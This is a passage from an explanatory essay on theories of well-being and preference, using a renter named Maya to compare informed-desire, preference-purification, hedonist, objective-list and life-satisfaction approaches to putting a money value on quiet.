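Maya has lived with traffic for years and knows roughly what else she could do with the money, but she has never paid for quiet by itself. If she would certainly pay $100 a month for it, would certainly not pay $200, and could go either way in between, then her brother is wrong to say that quiet is worth $400 a month to her, or $20. The standard view is right about these answers, and that is enough for many practical decisions. But if he says $146 and a friend says $160, none of her existing preferences makes one of them right and the other wrong.

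Once Maya has answered, she may well stick to her answer, and a strict behaviourist can then say that $146 has become her preference and so is what the quiet is worth to her. Ariely and colleagues cite Gary Becker's point that shoppers who picked at random from whatever they could afford would still, on average, buy less of a thing when its price rose, so we should be wary of reading too much into such consistency. The behaviourist can accept this, but must also accept that the quiet would have been worth a different amount to Maya if an estate agent had first mentioned a different number. Anyone who finds that hard to believe needs a reason for counting only some of her preferences.

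## Worth as what a person would want if informed and coherent

A person's preferences can be steady and still do her no good. Maya believes she stopped noticing the traffic years ago. She could give the same figure, $146, every day for a year, however anyone asked her, while the lorries went on waking her every night. Haste causes similar mistakes, as when a tenant signs a lease after a ten-minute viewing on a Sunday, when no lorries run. Addiction is harder to classify, because a smoker may know all the facts and still want the next cigarette more than anything else the money would buy, while wishing she didn't.

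People also fail to want things that would be good for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. It would be odd to conclude that pineapple would not be good for this person. The most influential theories that tie people's good to their desires are therefore based on the desires people would have if they knew more.

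### Railton's ideal adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton gave this idea its best-known form in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines an idealized version of any person A, called A+, who has complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill in choosing means to ends. We then ask what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were to find itself in A's actual position. The answer shows what is good for A.

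Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would know this and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how little he would enjoy them. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk isn't, even though he wants it.

For Railton, facts about the condition of Lonnie's body, his tastes, the available drinks and so on determine what is good for Lonnie. An informed Lonnie would be responding to those facts, and his opinion wouldn't itself make anything good for him. Railton therefore calls himself a realist about value. But because the facts include what Lonnie is disposed to like and want, what is good for him still depends on his attitudes in a way that a stricter realist would reject.

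Asking what A+ wants for itself would be simpler, but it would give the wrong answers. A+ already knows everything, so it has no use for more information, but Maya would learn a lot from a trial night in the courtyard flat. If her good were whatever an informed Maya wanted for herself, the trial night would be worth nothing to her. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining a thing by what would happen under some condition when meeting that condition would change the thing itself.

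Railton's wording may not fully escape the fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a philosophy blog post, describes a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent. His intelligence has not declined, but his informed self is far more intelligent than he is, so it would see a move into his position as a decline and want him to die. The post suggests asking the informed self to suppose that it is, and always has been, in the man's position, and then to say what to want, so that no decline is involved. Railton had foreseen this kind of trouble and compared it to how asking people about their preferences can change those preferences.

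### What an informed Maya would advise

The informed Maya knows that lorries wake her four times a night and that they, not her job, make her tired. She knows that the silence of the courtyard would unsettle her for a week or two, and that she would then sleep through the night. She also knows that paying $200 extra in rent would mean giving up some evenings out, and that paying $350 extra would mean giving up her painting class as well.

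Knowing all this, the informed Maya compares the two lives at different premiums. She would want the actual Maya to take the flat at $200 and at $250. At $350 she would want her to stay where she is, because the class matters more to Maya than the better sleep. Suppose her answer changes at $300. In the formula for Maya's preferences, quiet had a weight of b = 0.05. Solving 3,000(1 − e^(−b)) = 300 gives b = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, so the weight of quiet is roughly double what it was before she knew the facts.

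The informed Maya doesn't apply a general rule that sleep is good for people. If Maya didn't mind being tired, and it didn't interfere with anything she cared about, learning about the lorries might not change her figure. The facts could also lower it, for example if most of the noise came up through the floor from a workshop.

Nobody can consult A+, but Railton thinks people often learn about their interests by trial and error. Lonnie, still craving something familiar, happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up and feels better. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why. Maya might sleep well at her sister's house a few times and start to want a quiet bedroom. Plott similarly claims that people discover their preferences through practice, but Railton also gives an account of what they are discovering. He doesn't think the process is reliable,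 and says people can easily live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

### Street on being wrong by one's own lights

Sharon Street, an American philosopher known for an evolutionary argument against realism, argues that value depends on the judgements a person already holds. On her constructivism, something is a reason for Maya to act if the judgement that it is a reason holds up when checked against Maya's other judgements about reasons.

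*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, explains "withstanding scrutiny" with one of Street's examples. Someone thinks he has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way. According to Street, he can't at the same time think, in full awareness, that he has no reason at all to get on a plane. If he appeared to think so, he wouldn't really be judging that he had conclusive reason to get to Rome. Street extends the point to people who don't know the facts. If flying is the only way, the traveller has a reason to fly by his own standards, even if he believes there is a train.

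So Maya can be wrong about what is valuable for her, even though the only standard is her own values. If poor sleep stops her from painting, she has a reason to take the courtyard flat, even if she never realizes this.

Maya's values can also conflict. Suppose she earns $3,000 a month, pays $900 in rent, and firmly believes that nobody should spend more than a third of their income on rent. By that rule, she should pay at most $100 more a month for quiet. When judgements conflict, Street gives priority to the one that is more deeply the person's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. If Maya picked up the rent rule from a magazine but organises her life around painting, painting takes priority over the rule. She was then mistaken about her own values when she sincerely said that quiet couldn't be worth more than $100 to her.

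The handout objects that this brings in an assumption Street claims to do without. Suppose Ann judges that Ben has conclusive reason to go to Rome. Her judgements commit her to thinking that he has a reason to fly, but they obviously don't give him one. Why do Maya's judgements about herself give her reasons? Street replies that a person is, in an important sense, to be identified with her strongest and most central values. The handout argues that this reply is a claim about what people ought to do, and that no analysis of what valuing is will establish it.

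The objection matters because Street's theory tries to explain all reasons for action. Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, contrasts it with theories such as John Rawls's, which construct only truths about social justice. If Maya's two values were equally deep, then under Street's theory she would have no further fact about what matters to appeal to.

### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related theory when considering what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* introduces it with an example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the fridge, but you find only lemonade. You extrapolate your friend's volition when you judge that they would have asked for lemonade if they had known what was in the fridge, and so you bring it.

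Yudkowsky extrapolates in three directions, imagining that the person knows more facts, has considered more arguments, and understands and controls herself better. Considering more arguments adds to Railton's list, since a person could know every fact and never have thought about a particular argument. But some things that change people's minds are not good arguments. Arbital's example is a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. The theory therefore has to rely on the person's own standards to distinguish valid arguments from other things that would change her mind.

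The theory is mainly about what is right, but Arbital lists Railton's and John Harsanyi's ideal adviser theories among the academic views closest to it. The theory explains error in a similar way to those views. For each person at a given moment, "right" refers to whatever the extrapolation would produce, and people can be wrong about that just as they can miscount apples on a table. Taking a pill that changes what you think is right doesn't change what is right, because the standard still depends on your mind as it was before the pill.

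That last feature is less plausible for personal good. A pill that only made Maya believe quiet was worthless wouldn't make it so. But if a pill let her sleep soundly through the lorries and enjoy their rumble, quiet would be worth less to her afterwards.

### How economists purify preferences

The economist Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she had all the relevant information, always reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the best state of mind for making rational choices. He thought social policy should aim to satisfy people's true preferences, except antisocial ones such as those based on sadism or envy.

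Behavioural economists have since tried to infer such preferences from people's behaviour. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the common method, which it calls "preference purification", a term from Hausman. Economists treat choices that depend on irrelevant details as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. That list comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who use it to defend "nudges", which are changes to how choices are presented that steer people without removing options.

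Sometimes purification is uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though nobody doubts that they would rather pay less.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method that stays close to observed choices. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. Suppose Maya always takes the quiet flat at a premium of $100 and never at $200, but at $150 her decision depends on which figure the estate agent mentions first. Then the quiet flat is better for her at $100 and worse at $200, and the method gives no ranking at $150. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard choices that a person made when she couldn't properly take in or process the relevant information. This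 works well if Maya made a few decisions while half asleep, but badly if she has misunderstood the effect of noise all her life, since an economist might have to discard every choice she has made about it.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker instead estimate the size of the bias and subtract it. They consider a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier survey answers. Suppose the patient said that living with her condition was exactly as good as having an operation with a 90 per cent chance of restoring full health and a 10 per cent chance of killing her. If death is 0 and full health is 1, applying expected utility theory to her answer without correction gives life with the condition a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90.

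Bleichrodt and his co-authors think that expected utility theory describes how people should choose, but that prospect theory, developed by Kahneman and Tversky, is a better description of how they do choose. In prospect theory people give extra weight to losses and distort probabilities. On the average figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a 90 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 0.71, and a 10 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 0.17. If life with the condition has value u, the operation offers a gain of 1 − u and risks a loss of u. The patient's answer then means that

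0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u,

which gives u ≈ 0.65.

Suppose the available operation has an 80 per cent chance of success. The doctor shouldn't operate if the threshold is the patient's own answer of 0.90, but should if it is the corrected figure of 0.65. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would prefer an interviewer to ask the patient to reconsider, and they offer the correction for cases where nobody can. But if her reluctance to risk what she had was part of what she cared about, rather than an error, a doctor who follows the corrected figure overrules her.

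### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

The same problem arises with much smaller stakes. Infante and colleagues agree that students in the mug experiment had no good reason to value a mug more than twice as highly just because they already owned it. But we can't tell from this whether the owners' $7.12 was too high or the choosers' $3.12 was too low.

Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who eats in a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay slightly extra for it. To find out what Joe really prefers, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but otherwise has the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and exactly what it would do to his health. He could apply a correct formula for weighing enjoyment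 against health if there were one, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. If there isn't one, his reasoning may leave the choice open, in which case he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter and would not be making a mistake by taking it.

If a rational person must have a settled preference, SuperReasoner could adopt one, arbitrarily if necessary, but it would be very strained to say that this preference had been hidden inside Joe all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioural economists have assumed, without evidence, that each of us has an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences our psychology distorts.

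Hausman replied that economists can identify Joe's purified preference without supposing that he has a rational agent inside him. If Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then they matter more to him than sweets, and the cake was a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, responded by adding to the story that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for it, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. They ask why his feelings at the mirror should take priority over those he might have had in the cafeteria.

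Hausman's reply works for some people. A smoker who regrets every cigarette, wherever she is and whatever her mood, gives good evidence that smoking goes against what she cares about. But the reply fails when a person's regrets change with the setting as much as her choices do.

Another reply gives up the idea that purified preferences come from anybody's reasoning. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner agent. A person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. We can then say that Joe's preferences ought to be consistent without claiming that consistent ones already exist in his head.

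But inconsistent preferences can usually become consistent in more than one way. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives the example of someone comparing three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nearest countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

If the renter always prefers the flat that wins on two counts out of three, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. Thoma grants that she ought to get out of this circle, since an estate agent who charged a fee for every change of mind could take her money indefinitely. She can get out by reversing any one of the three preferences. C comes out best if she reverses her preference for D over C, D if she reverses E over D, and E if she reverses C over E. Her own desires may not determine which preference she should reverse.

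The fallacy Thoma describes is to infer that, because people ought to have precise preferences, economists can measure their welfare precisely before those preferences exist. She worries that economists will substitute their own values for the missing preferences. Discussions of nudging tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier food, and on her account the method of Bleichrodt and his co-authors imposes a neutral attitude to risk. Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids the fallacy because it leaves some options unranked.

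### Whether one mind could know enough

An ideal adviser has to know what each option would be like, which may be impossible for some options. Sobel, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Velleman all raised versions of this objection between 1988 and 1995. In Sobel's example, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have would have to experience each one as someone who had never kissed anybody, which is no longer possible after the first few. Rosati argued that memory is not the only obstacle, because what a person can appreciate depends on her character, and no single character could fully appreciate every life that someone might lead. A monk who loves silence and a restless, competitive person who loves the trading floor may each be unable to appreciate what the other finds there.

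For Maya this is a minor problem. Her adviser would have to imagine a month in each of two flats, and people do something like that whenever they ask a friend who has moved. The adviser may fail to imagine the relief of a first quiet night after years of lorry noise, but that relief is a small part of what matters over a tenancy. The objection is much stronger against using an ideal adviser to rank whole lives.

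Loeb also raised the problem that two copies of Maya could learn the same facts in different orders and end up wanting different things. Suppose one starts with a frightening article about noise and heart disease, and from then on hears every lorry as a threat. The other starts by learning what the extra rent could do for her painting. They may still disagree once both know everything.

Railton had considered this possibility. He suggests that we are fairly confident about how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and that we could build up to full information by many small changes. But he admits that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the final desires, which he calls "a big 'if'". The noise experiments give us reason to doubt this, because the order of the questions changed what people asked for even though they had heard the noise for themselves.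 Perfect memory might not remove such effects, and A+ has nothing else that obviously would.

### Why informed desires should count for more

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). As Sobel reports, he compared idealisation to looking after a watch. We charge the battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and we would have no reason to charge it. Similarly, correcting Maya's desires makes sense if they are evidence of what is good for her, but it's unclear why they need correcting if they determine what is good for her. Enoch suspects that philosophers start from actual desires, see that these give bad results, and adjust the theory until the results improve.

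Sobel replies with a different comparison. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you would have her cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order of the flavours. These steps ensure that she is responding to how each one tastes, rather than to the toothpaste she used beforehand, and they don't assume that there is a flavour she ought to like. Similarly, when Maya puts a low value on quiet, she is valuing a kind of quiet that wouldn't affect her sleep, which the courtyard flat doesn't offer. Her informed preference is about the flat as it is.

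Sobel's reply seems right about Maya, but it justifies only part of what others have built into their ideal advisers. It supports giving people accurate information about what the options are like, without explaining why they should also have more self-control, more consistent preferences or longer exposure to arguments. If Joe knows exactly what the cake would be like and what it would do to him, Sobel's argument gives us no reason to overrule him. Enoch maintained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the original problem remains.

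Information can also change what people want without giving them a good reason for the change. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes an imaginary quirk of human psychology that would make anyone who learned all the facts about snails want to count blades of grass for its own sake. It's hard to believe that counting grass would therefore be good for us. A commenter on the post replies that informed people would also know the strange origin of this desire, and might want to be rid of it. This reply would help in many cases, but only if people cared where their desires came from.

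The theory could let new information change only Maya's choice of means, not her ultimate aims. But the post questions what purpose A+ would then serve, since we could just say that her good is whatever best achieves her current aims.

Zhuang (2025) argues that the full-information account either is circular or fails to show why an informed self's wishes should have any authority over a person. On why those wishes should matter to a person, Railton says only that if Maya learned that a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want quiet more, she would presumably feel that this counted in favour of moving. He concedes that logic may not require her to feel this.

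### When there is one answer, several or none

The procedure gives a single answer most reliably when a person's aims are clear and she lacks only facts. Lonnie wants to feel better, and the household buying electricity wants to pay less. In such cases, the order in which they learn the facts is unlikely to matter, and an adviser has little to weigh.

This account can give more than one answer, for different reasons. An informed person might find two options equally appealing. Railton accepts this, and says it makes a person's good pluralistic but not problematic. The renter comparing flats C, D and E poses a harder problem. Each of the three ways to make her preferences consistent ranks a different flat first, without a tie, and consistency gives her no way to choose among the rankings. Order effects would create the same problem, with a different ranking for each order in which a person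 might learn the facts.

There may be no answer to which of two lives is better if no possible mind could appreciate both, because then no adviser's preference could settle the question. On Street's view, there may also be no answer when two of a person's deepest values conflict and neither is deeper than the other.

Suppose every reasonable way of informing Maya and sorting out her preferences puts the value of quiet between $220 and $350 a month. Then she should take the courtyard flat at the market premium of $200, and her brother's $146 is too low, although it was within the range of what she would actually have paid. If her friends disagree about whether the right figure is $260 or $300, neither side is correct. But if the range ran from $50 to $500, even a perfect adviser couldn't tell her whether to move.

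## Worth that does not depend on what a person wants

Even the ideal adviser theory starts from what Maya wants. If she wouldn't care about unbroken sleep even after learning everything about it, the theory implies that it does her no good in itself. Realists think she could know all the facts, have perfectly consistent preferences and still be wrong about what the quiet is worth to her.

### People who seem to want the wrong things

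In *Taking Prudence Seriously*, the philosopher Guy Fletcher describes three people whose desires lead them away from what would be good for them. Cult Colin grew up in a cult and believes that humanity needs him to suffer. Escaping would fulfil none of his desires, though he would have a much better life outside. Depressed Dave is so ill that staying alive would fulfil none of his desires, but with medical help he would later live well. Educating Emily is a child who wants only to watch cartoons and eat ice cream, so going to school would give her nothing she wants.

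Fletcher thinks each of them has a reason to do what they don't want to do. Dave's depression has left him with no desires that getting help would serve. We don't conclude that he has less reason to get help, and if anything, his lack of such desires shows how badly he needs it.

Fletcher argues against the view that people have a reason to do something only if it promotes a desire they have, not against the view that a good life consists in getting what one wants. As he points out, someone who holds the second view can agree that Colin should leave the cult if he would have more of his desires fulfilled outside it. The cases therefore count against the claim that worth depends on present desires, but it might still depend on desires of some other kind.

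A defender of informed preferences can say that Colin is mistaken about what his suffering achieves, and that an informed Colin would want the actual Colin to get out. Similarly, an informed Emily would know what it is like to read a novel or have an interesting job, and would want the actual Emily to go to school. But going to school would give Emily many of the desires that make it look worthwhile. Her adviser has to choose between the desires of an educated Emily and those of an uneducated one, and has only a small child's tastes to base the choice on.

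Dave's case is harder, because a depressed person can know that treatment works and still not care. Harsanyi would ask what Dave would prefer in the best state of mind for making rational choices, which presumably excludes severe depression. A defender of this view then has to explain why depression is a bad state for making choices. Answering that depression stops people from wanting what is good for them would be circular if what is good for them is whatever they would want in a good state.

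We can also remove Colin's false belief. Suppose he knows that his suffering helps nobody, and after long reflection still wants to suffer. The defender can say that we are failing to imagine Colin properly, or accept that suffering is good for him, but neither reply is comfortable.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a man whose preferences are odder still. He cares about his pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those he will have on a future Tuesday, which don't matter to him at all. On Sunday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will hate it. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational.

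One reply is to count the desires a person has throughout his life, not only those he has when he chooses. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, and that desire counts against his choice. This gives the right answer, but it assumes that Tuesday's desires matter as much as Sunday's, which the man rejects on Sunday. Sharon Street argues instead that if we imagine such a person in enough detail, with values that really do fit together, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake.

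The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who live with long deprivation often stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty of the widows did, although the widows were probably no healthier. If we went by what the widows said, we would conclude that they had little need of a doctor.

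Information would often solve this problem. A woman who has never been to school may place little value on education because she doesn't know what it would be like or what she could do afterwards. But suppose she knows all this and still thinks education isn't for people like her. The defender could discount preferences shaped by deprivation, but all of us adapt our preferences to our circumstances. A 40-year-old who stops wanting to be a ballet dancer is being sensible. It is hard to explain why this adaptation is healthy and the first woman's isn't without relying on a view of what is good for people. This seems to be the realist's best argument, because it doesn't rely on examples of people with bizarre desires.

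### How life feels

If Maya's wants don't determine what is good for her, something else must, assuming there are facts about it at all. The simplest proposal is hedonism, the view that only the quality of her experience matters. Pleasure and pain are in her mind, but hedonists think pain is bad for her whether or not she cares about avoiding it. They would say the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is wrong because agony feels just as bad on a Tuesday.

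In the 1990s Daniel Kahneman revived Bentham's idea of measuring experience directly. He distinguished decision utility, which economists infer from choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels. To find the experienced utility of an episode, we rate each moment as positive, negative or neutral, multiply each rating by how long it lasts, and add up the results:

total = u₁ × t₁ + u₂ × t₂ + …

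where u is the rating and t is the time. In a paper with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, Kahneman set out what this requires. The order of the moments must make no difference except through how they feel, and the ratings must be on a scale where an hour at 2 is exactly as good as two hours at 1. Ordinary ratings don't automatically have that property.

People's choices don't always follow this sum. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used in each. They told the students to expect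 a third trial and let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Students also reported their discomfort throughout on a meter that ran from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials, and over the extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points. If discomfort fell steadily, the long trial added about 210 point-seconds of it. Yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points. In a second experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

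Kahneman and his co-authors' explanation is that memories of pain depend mostly on the worst moment and the last one, and the long trial had a better ending. How long an experience lasts seems to matter little. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) found the same with pleasant and unpleasant film clips. In another study, colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but the length had no significant effect on how bad patients later said the procedure had been.

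Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just finished the first 60 seconds would turn down a towel and stay in the slowly warming water. One student, after comparing how long the trials lasted, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

The students had tried both options, so we shouldn't assume that experience corrects mistaken preferences. But the result doesn't show that only what people feel at the time matters. On average, the students wrongly remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, and an ideal adviser with a perfect memory would correct that mistake. It also isn't always foolish to care about memories, since a bad one may last for years. The researchers ask whether a doctor may prolong a painful procedure just to give it a gentler ending. Few patients would agree beforehand, but many who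 had tried both versions would choose the longer one. The researchers admit that it may not be clear which preference should count.

### Goods other than experience

Experience doesn't seem to be all that matters. Fletcher quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall about someone who happily believes their novel has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. If only experience matters, the illusion is as good for the novelist as real success would be, provided it feels the same and lasts. Many people think the novelist is missing something.

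Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people in themselves. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) suggests loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Some lists include health. Quiet isn't on any of these lists, but it could help Maya sleep, finish her paintings and be better company for her sister.

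Railton objected to theories of this kind because he thought a person's good must be able to engage that person, a requirement philosophers call resonance. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good." If Maya took up chess because it was on somebody's list, and years later it still didn't interest her, it would be strange to insist that it was doing her good.

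Fletcher replies that nobody can have the goods on his list without being engaged by them. Friendship involves affection, and achievement involves succeeding at something one aimed for. Maya's attitudes therefore affect how much friendship she has, but don't determine whether friendship is good for her. This is a good reply for Fletcher's list, but it doesn't work for health, which a person can have without caring about it. It also doesn't fully satisfy someone who shares Railton's intuition. Fletcher's list includes pleasure, and he accepts that on a hedonist view, pleasure is good even for an ascetic who doesn't want it.

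Critics also often complain that the lists are arbitrary. Fletcher answers that explanation has to stop somewhere in every theory. Hedonists can't say much about why only pleasure is good for people, nor can desire theorists about why getting what one wants is good. We can at least test a list by imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods, then adding something, such as knowledge, to one of the lives. If that life now seems better, we have some evidence that knowledge belongs on the list, unless something already on the list explains the improvement.

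That defence covers what goes on the list, but not how much each item counts. Fletcher deliberately leaves that open. Desire theories can use the strength of a person's desires as weights, but a list has no such ready source of weights. Rast (2024), in *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement*, compares two knives, one of which is sharper but has a worse handle. Both differences are matters of fact, but which knife is better overall depends on how much sharpness counts against the handle. If the courtyard flat would help Maya's painting but take her away from a neighbour who has become a close friend, she can't work out from the list alone whether to move.

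### From a better life to a sum of money

Even if we knew exactly how much good the quiet would do Maya, we would still need to express that good as an amount of money. The natural way is to ask what else she could do with the money and how much good that would do her.

Take the experience account. Suppose that the lorries keep Maya awake for 40 minutes a night, time she rates at −3, and that being less tired would lift two hours of each day from 0 to 1. Quiet would then gain her 2 + 2 = 4 point-hours a day, or 120 a month. An evening out costs her $40 and lifts four hours from 0 to 3, which is 12 point-hours. A month of quiet would do her as much good as ten evenings out, so it's worth $400, if the tenth evening is as enjoyable as the first.

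This calculation doesn't use her preferences, but it depends on the assumption that a rating of 3 is three times as intense as a rating of 1. If a 3 is six times as intense, then quiet gains her 180 point-hours a month and an evening out gains her 24, so the quiet is worth seven and a half evenings, or $300, even though nothing in her life has changed.

Health economists face a similar choice when they use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. They score other states by asking people questions like the one about the risky operation, or how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. If a year of Maya's broken sleep scored 0.97, curing it would gain 0.03 of a QALY. The UK government values a whole QALY at roughly £70,000, so the cure would be worth about £2,100 a year. Both numbers come from preferences. The 0.97 reflects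 the trade-offs people say they would make, and the £70,000 ultimately comes from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

Life-satisfaction valuation, the method Fujiwara described, tries to do without such trade-offs. It has four steps.

1. Researchers ask a large number of people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. They estimate how much a good such as quiet raises the answers, with income, health and so on held fixed. Suppose the answer is 0.1 points.
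3. They estimate how much income raises the answers, often by assuming that satisfaction rises by β times the natural logarithm of income.
4. They work out what loss of income would cancel the gain.

For Maya, the last step is the earlier WTP formula with b = 0.1/β:

WTP = 3,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1/β)).

The dollar value depends heavily on β. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) reports estimates of 0.35 to 0.50 for the long-run effect of income, which it describes as the most robust, and another of 1.7 from Fujiwara's work. At 1.7 the quiet is worth $171 a month to Maya, and at 0.35 it's worth $746. The smaller β gives the larger sum because it means money adds less to people's satisfaction, so it takes more money to make up for noise.

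The paper recommended £13,000 for a one-point gain lasting a year, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. With a β of 0.35, the figure would have been about £80,000, more than the value of an entire year of life. The paper considered sums like that implausibly high compared with existing government appraisals, and consistency with those appraisals was one of its criteria for choosing a method. It based the £10,000 on the value of a QALY, so the method still relies on the preferences it was supposed to avoid. The calculation also requires a decision about how many points separate good health from a life no better than death. If the difference is seven points, £70,000 a year comes to £10,000 a point, but if it is five, it comes to £14,000.

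HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* reports that the government's guidance adopted the £13,000 figure. In June 2026 an MP asked whether the guidance would change, and the Chancellor cited a February update of the wider appraisal manual that reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

A flat rate per point also implies that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 8 to 9. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) argues that this doesn't follow even if each point represents the same increase in satisfaction, because equal increases needn't be equally valuable. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asked people in the UK how valuable it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. Their answers could be used to weight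 gains at each level, but those weights would be value judgements.

Life satisfaction may also depend on what people want. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories based on it are a kind of desire theory, since they let people judge for themselves how well their lives are going. If so, they also have Sen's problem, because someone who has learned to expect little may report being fairly satisfied.

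### Whether happiness reports have a usable scale

Some economists doubt that these scales allow even simple comparisons. Suppose three people in one town answer 6, 6 and 6, and three in another answer 3, 5 and 9. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.67. But we don't know that the steps between numbers on the scale are equal. If equal steps would put the person who answered 9 at 12, the second town's average rises to 6.67, which is higher than the first town's.

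Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that this problem is widespread. They reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that whether men had become happier relative to women depended on whether happiness follows a normal distribution or a log-normal one, which has a long upper tail.

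One reply is to compare medians. The middle person in the first town answered 6 and the middle person in the second answered 5, and stretching the scale doesn't change their order. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that comparing medians removes the reversals in the earlier results. This helps if we want to know which town is happier, but to put a price on quiet we need to know how much quiet improves people's lives, and stretching the scale changes that.

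*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close the steps on a life-satisfaction scale are to equal, since a small departure may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured this by asking people in the US and UK to arrange sliders along a line to show how far apart the points were when they used the scale. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale, the average was about 0.17. Around 36 per cent of people said they had meant the steps to be equal.

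They then reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on wellbeing. When they allowed any amount of stretching, they could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of the estimates. With departures no larger than 0.20, they could reverse about a quarter of the estimates, but hardly any of the main results that had been statistically significant.

Amounts of money are much less secure. Using American data, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated that a person with the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for the effect of unemployment. If the same modest departures from equal steps are allowed, the sum could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Such surveys can therefore give good evidence that quiet improves people's lives but leave a wide range for its worth in money, even before anyone chooses a β.

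### Knowing better and having the right to decide

If Maya can be wrong about what is good for her, someone else may know better, and many people worry that this leads to paternalism. Fletcher answers in a footnote that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may force it on you.

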